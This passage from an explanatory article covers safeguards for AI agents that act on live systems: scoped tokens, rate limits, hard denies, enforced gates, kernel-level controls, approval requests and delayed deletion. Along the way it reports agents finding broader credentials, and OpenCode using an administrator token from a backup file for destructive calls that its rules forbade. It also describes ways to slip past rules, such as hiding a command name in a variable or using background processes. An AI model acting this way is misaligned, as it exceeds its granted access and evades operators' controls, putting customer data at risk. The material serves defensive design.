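Narrow credentials limit what an action can reach if the filter misses it. The token in the PocketOS case gave access to everything in the customer's Railway account. Railway offers tokens for a single project or environment, and a token limited to the test environment should not have worked on a production volume. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's interface made the broad token the easiest choice. A narrow token protects little if the agent can find a broader one on the same computer, as the PocketOS agent did.

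A rate limit gives people time to notice a mistake. Atlassian's script deleted all 883 sites in 23 minutes, and staff connected it to customers' complaints 75 minutes after it started. If the API had allowed only ten site deletions an hour and staff had made the connection just as quickly, they could have stopped the script after about 13 sites, though with fewer complaints they might have taken longer.

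Staged rollout applies a change to a small batch and checks the result before continuing. The batch has to come from the same list as the rest. Atlassian's first 30 sites came from a different list, so their success was no evidence that the change would work on the other 883.

### Rules that no score can override

Rate limits help little when a single call does all the damage, such as one that publishes a password. For these calls, an operator can set rules that apply no matter how safe the filter rates the call.

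Auto mode has "hard denies", a category of actions that its classifier should never approve, even if the user asks. According to Anthropic, the category includes sending code or secrets outside the company, and operators can add their own rules. A user who wants such an action must leave auto mode or run the command personally. For these actions, the classifier no longer has to judge whether the user consented, and errors in that judgment caused most of its misses in March. It can still miss an action by failing to recognize that the command belongs to the category.

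Claude Code applies the permission rules in a user's settings before it runs the classifier, so a prohibition in those rules does not depend on a model's judgement. Vorwerck reports that engineers at the self-driving technology company Nuro use their settings to forbid the most dangerous commands, such as ones that delete a folder and everything in it.

These rules can depend on how the agent writes a command. In Yang's example, storing the name of the delete command in a variable hides it from a rule that searches for that name. A permission on the shop's server, such as "this token cannot delete customers", is harder to evade because it applies to the action, however the command is worded.

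### Written instructions compared with an enforced gate

Many companies write their rules for an agent in a file that it reads. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, November 2026) compared such a file with an enforced gate, using four coding agents. Three of them (Claude Code, Codex CLI, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model) faced tasks with a forbidden shortcut. The shortcuts were an old route marked "do not use", a destructive administrator command, an instruction planted in material the agent read, and an invented software package.

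Dhuri switched off the agents' permission prompts. For the three shortcuts that involved web requests, the gate was a filter that checked requests to a mock service against a fixed list of forbidden ones, without using an AI model.

Agents tried a forbidden request in 5 of the 90 runs behind the gate, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it. All 5 runs used OpenCode, and the gate blocked all the forbidden requests. In another 45 runs with no gate and a neutral file without relevant rules, forbidden requests reached the service in 7, and the service refused them in 3 of those.

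In one of the gated runs, the rules file barred OpenCode from using any credential it had not been given for the task and required a second person to confirm destructive calls. OpenCode sent seven requests to a destructive route anyway, one of them with an administrator's token from a backup file. It then cited the confirmation requirement in its final message.

The file may still have influenced the agents. In all five runs of the destructive task without the file, OpenCode used an access token it had found, and the token reached the service. With the file, OpenCode tried to use a found token once in five runs, and the gate blocked the attempt.

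The study can't show how well the rules file works alone, because an error in Dhuri's script left the gate on in every web-request run with the rules file or with no file. The file also made Codex CLI worse at ordinary programming tasks. The agent applied one of the file's rules more broadly than Dhuri intended, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%.

A company can use written instructions to explain what it wants, but it should not rely on them to prevent damage. The fixed gate is also limited because somebody has to list the forbidden requests in advance.

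### Actions that no control checks

Even a perfect rule has no effect on an action that never reaches it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) identifies 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and compares eight arrangements of controls, from none to enforcement in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

A gateway that receives only tool calls sent over HTTP is sure to check just one of the 15 paths. Permission checks inside the agent's own software cover five. Another five paths, including background processes that outlive the approved call and jobs that the agent hands to a scheduler, bypass every control outside the kernel. Combining several such controls gives an operator more information about the calls they check but leaves these five paths open.

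Most of these results come from analysing the designs. Toyoda and colleagues tested only four of the paths, using 15 actions. A gateway combined with the agent software's permission checks examined all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions ran unchecked. A kernel-level control examined seven of those eight and none of the tool calls, so together they would have examined 14 of the 15 actions.

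However, the kernel-level control has little information about each action. It can detect that a program connected to the shop's server, but not whether the request updated a mailing list or deleted every customer. The study also measured only whether controls checked an action, not whether they correctly allowed or blocked it.

Blocking a path can be easier than checking every action that uses it. When Toyoda and colleagues cut off direct network access, the two actions that needed it failed. The PocketOS agent also sent its request directly over the network, so a similar restriction could have stopped the request. The best place to control access to customer records is the shop's own server, because every path to the records ends there.

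### Keeping human approval for what cannot be undone

Some irreversible actions are legitimate, such as permanently deleting customer records. A person can approve these because they know what they meant by their request, which is information the filter often lacks. But in Anthropic's test people refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, so requests for approval need to be rare and easy to judge.

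Approval requests would not be rare if an agent had to ask before every action that can't easily be undone. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless sessions of customer-service and office work under a policy of this kind. It would have required 1,904 approvals, more than one for every five calls, and about 85% of the sessions that had originally succeeded would have needed at least one. A much simpler rule, requiring approval for every change, would have led to 1,895.

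At that rate, an agent making 200 calls a day would need about 43 approvals. If it had to ask only about irreversible actions, and these made up 0.8% of its calls, as in Anthropic's data, it would need one or two. The comparison is rough because the types of work differ, but it suggests that an operator should first make as many actions as possible reversible, then require approval only for the rest.

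The approval request should describe an action's effects in words that the reader can check. Atlassian's reviewers had a list of identifiers, but they needed to know that each one stood for a customer's entire site. A single request can also cover a whole plan. Users seem to read plans more carefully than single commands, since they reject plans far more often.

If the gate crashes, the action should wait. Yang's AgentTrust calls for human review whenever its model is unavailable, whereas the fail-open gate in *Reason Less, Verify More* would let the action run.

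### The bulk deletion with these safeguards in place

Suppose the shop gives its agent a token that lets it read customer records, request previews and mark accounts for deletion, but not delete anything. The manager again types "clean up inactive accounts", and the gate misses the problem at every step.

The agent first requests a preview. The server finds 4,000 inactive accounts, of which 150 have a valid warranty and 20 others an open order. A fixed rule removes these 170, leaving 3,830. A miss at this step wastes some computing time, as it would in testing, unless the agent leaks the list. The preview should therefore leave out names and email addresses, and the shop should block the agent from sending data to outside addresses.

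The server then saves the list and asks the manager to confirm it. In the request, the manager sees that 3,830 accounts will close now and disappear permanently after 30 days, along with a sample of the accounts and an option to take the customers off the mailing list instead. The confirmation applies only to the saved list, so the agent cannot add accounts later. If the gate has let through something the manager didn't want, the miss takes up a minute of the manager's time, provided the manager reads the request.

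If the manager confirms the wrong list, the server suspends the accounts but keeps the data. It starts with 100 random accounts and continues the next day if nobody reports a problem. In a November update on its own safeguards, Atlassian (2022) described a similar system that suspends a site for 14 days before deleting it. A miss at this step can lock customers out and lose the shop some orders, but staff can restore the accounts.

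People who have not ordered for two years seldom try to log in, so a month without complaints would be weak evidence that the list was right. The shop should email them before the deadline. Because nobody can unsend an email, the manager should approve its text along with the list.

After 30 days, a separate program prepares the final purge. It leaves out anyone who has objected or placed an order, and a person approves the rest. The agent's token cannot start this program, so a miss by the gate can no longer destroy customer data by itself. Data is now permanently lost only if the preview omits a reason for keeping the account, the customer ignores the email, and a person approves the mistake twice. This could still happen to the customer whose machine breaks a year later, if the warranty was missing from the database. Keeping a backup longer would reduce that risk.

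The gate can therefore be less strict about marking accounts than about destroying them.

### Delay, upkeep and shared blind spots

Delaying deletion can also do harm. Netflix engineers warn that failing to delete data can break privacy law, raise storage costs and erode customers' trust (InfoQ, 2025). Google considers long delays impractical for systems that must guarantee prompt deletion. The shop would need a faster route for customers who ask it to erase their data, with a person's approval replacing the 30-day wait.

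Safeguards also need maintenance. Google advises companies to test continuously whether they can restore their backups, because recovery can break without anyone noticing. Tool labels take work too, and people may disagree about them. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools by how reversible their effects are. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the original labels, and most of the other ratings were stricter.

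Several safeguards can fail for the same reason. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of unsafe calls. If their errors are independent, only 1% of unsafe calls get past both. But if half of each check's misses come from a shared blind spot, about 5% get past both, and the second check adds much less than it seems to. At Atlassian, the staging test, the peer review and the first production run all failed to reveal the wrong identifiers. A second language model that reads the same vague sentence from the shop's manager may well misread it the same way.

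These are good reasons to choose a few safeguards that work in different ways. Google recommends protections that are independent of each other, and Meta's RADAR combines fixed exclusions, a risk score, a language model's review and a waiting period. Delayed deletion and a token that cannot purge accounts both still work if the agent, the gate and the manager all misunderstand the request, because neither depends on anyone recognizing the danger beforehand.

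A small shop that can maintain only a few safeguards should start with those two, since neither requires a prediction about each call. But they don't protect against leaks, so an agent that can read customer records should not also be allowed to send data outside the shop.
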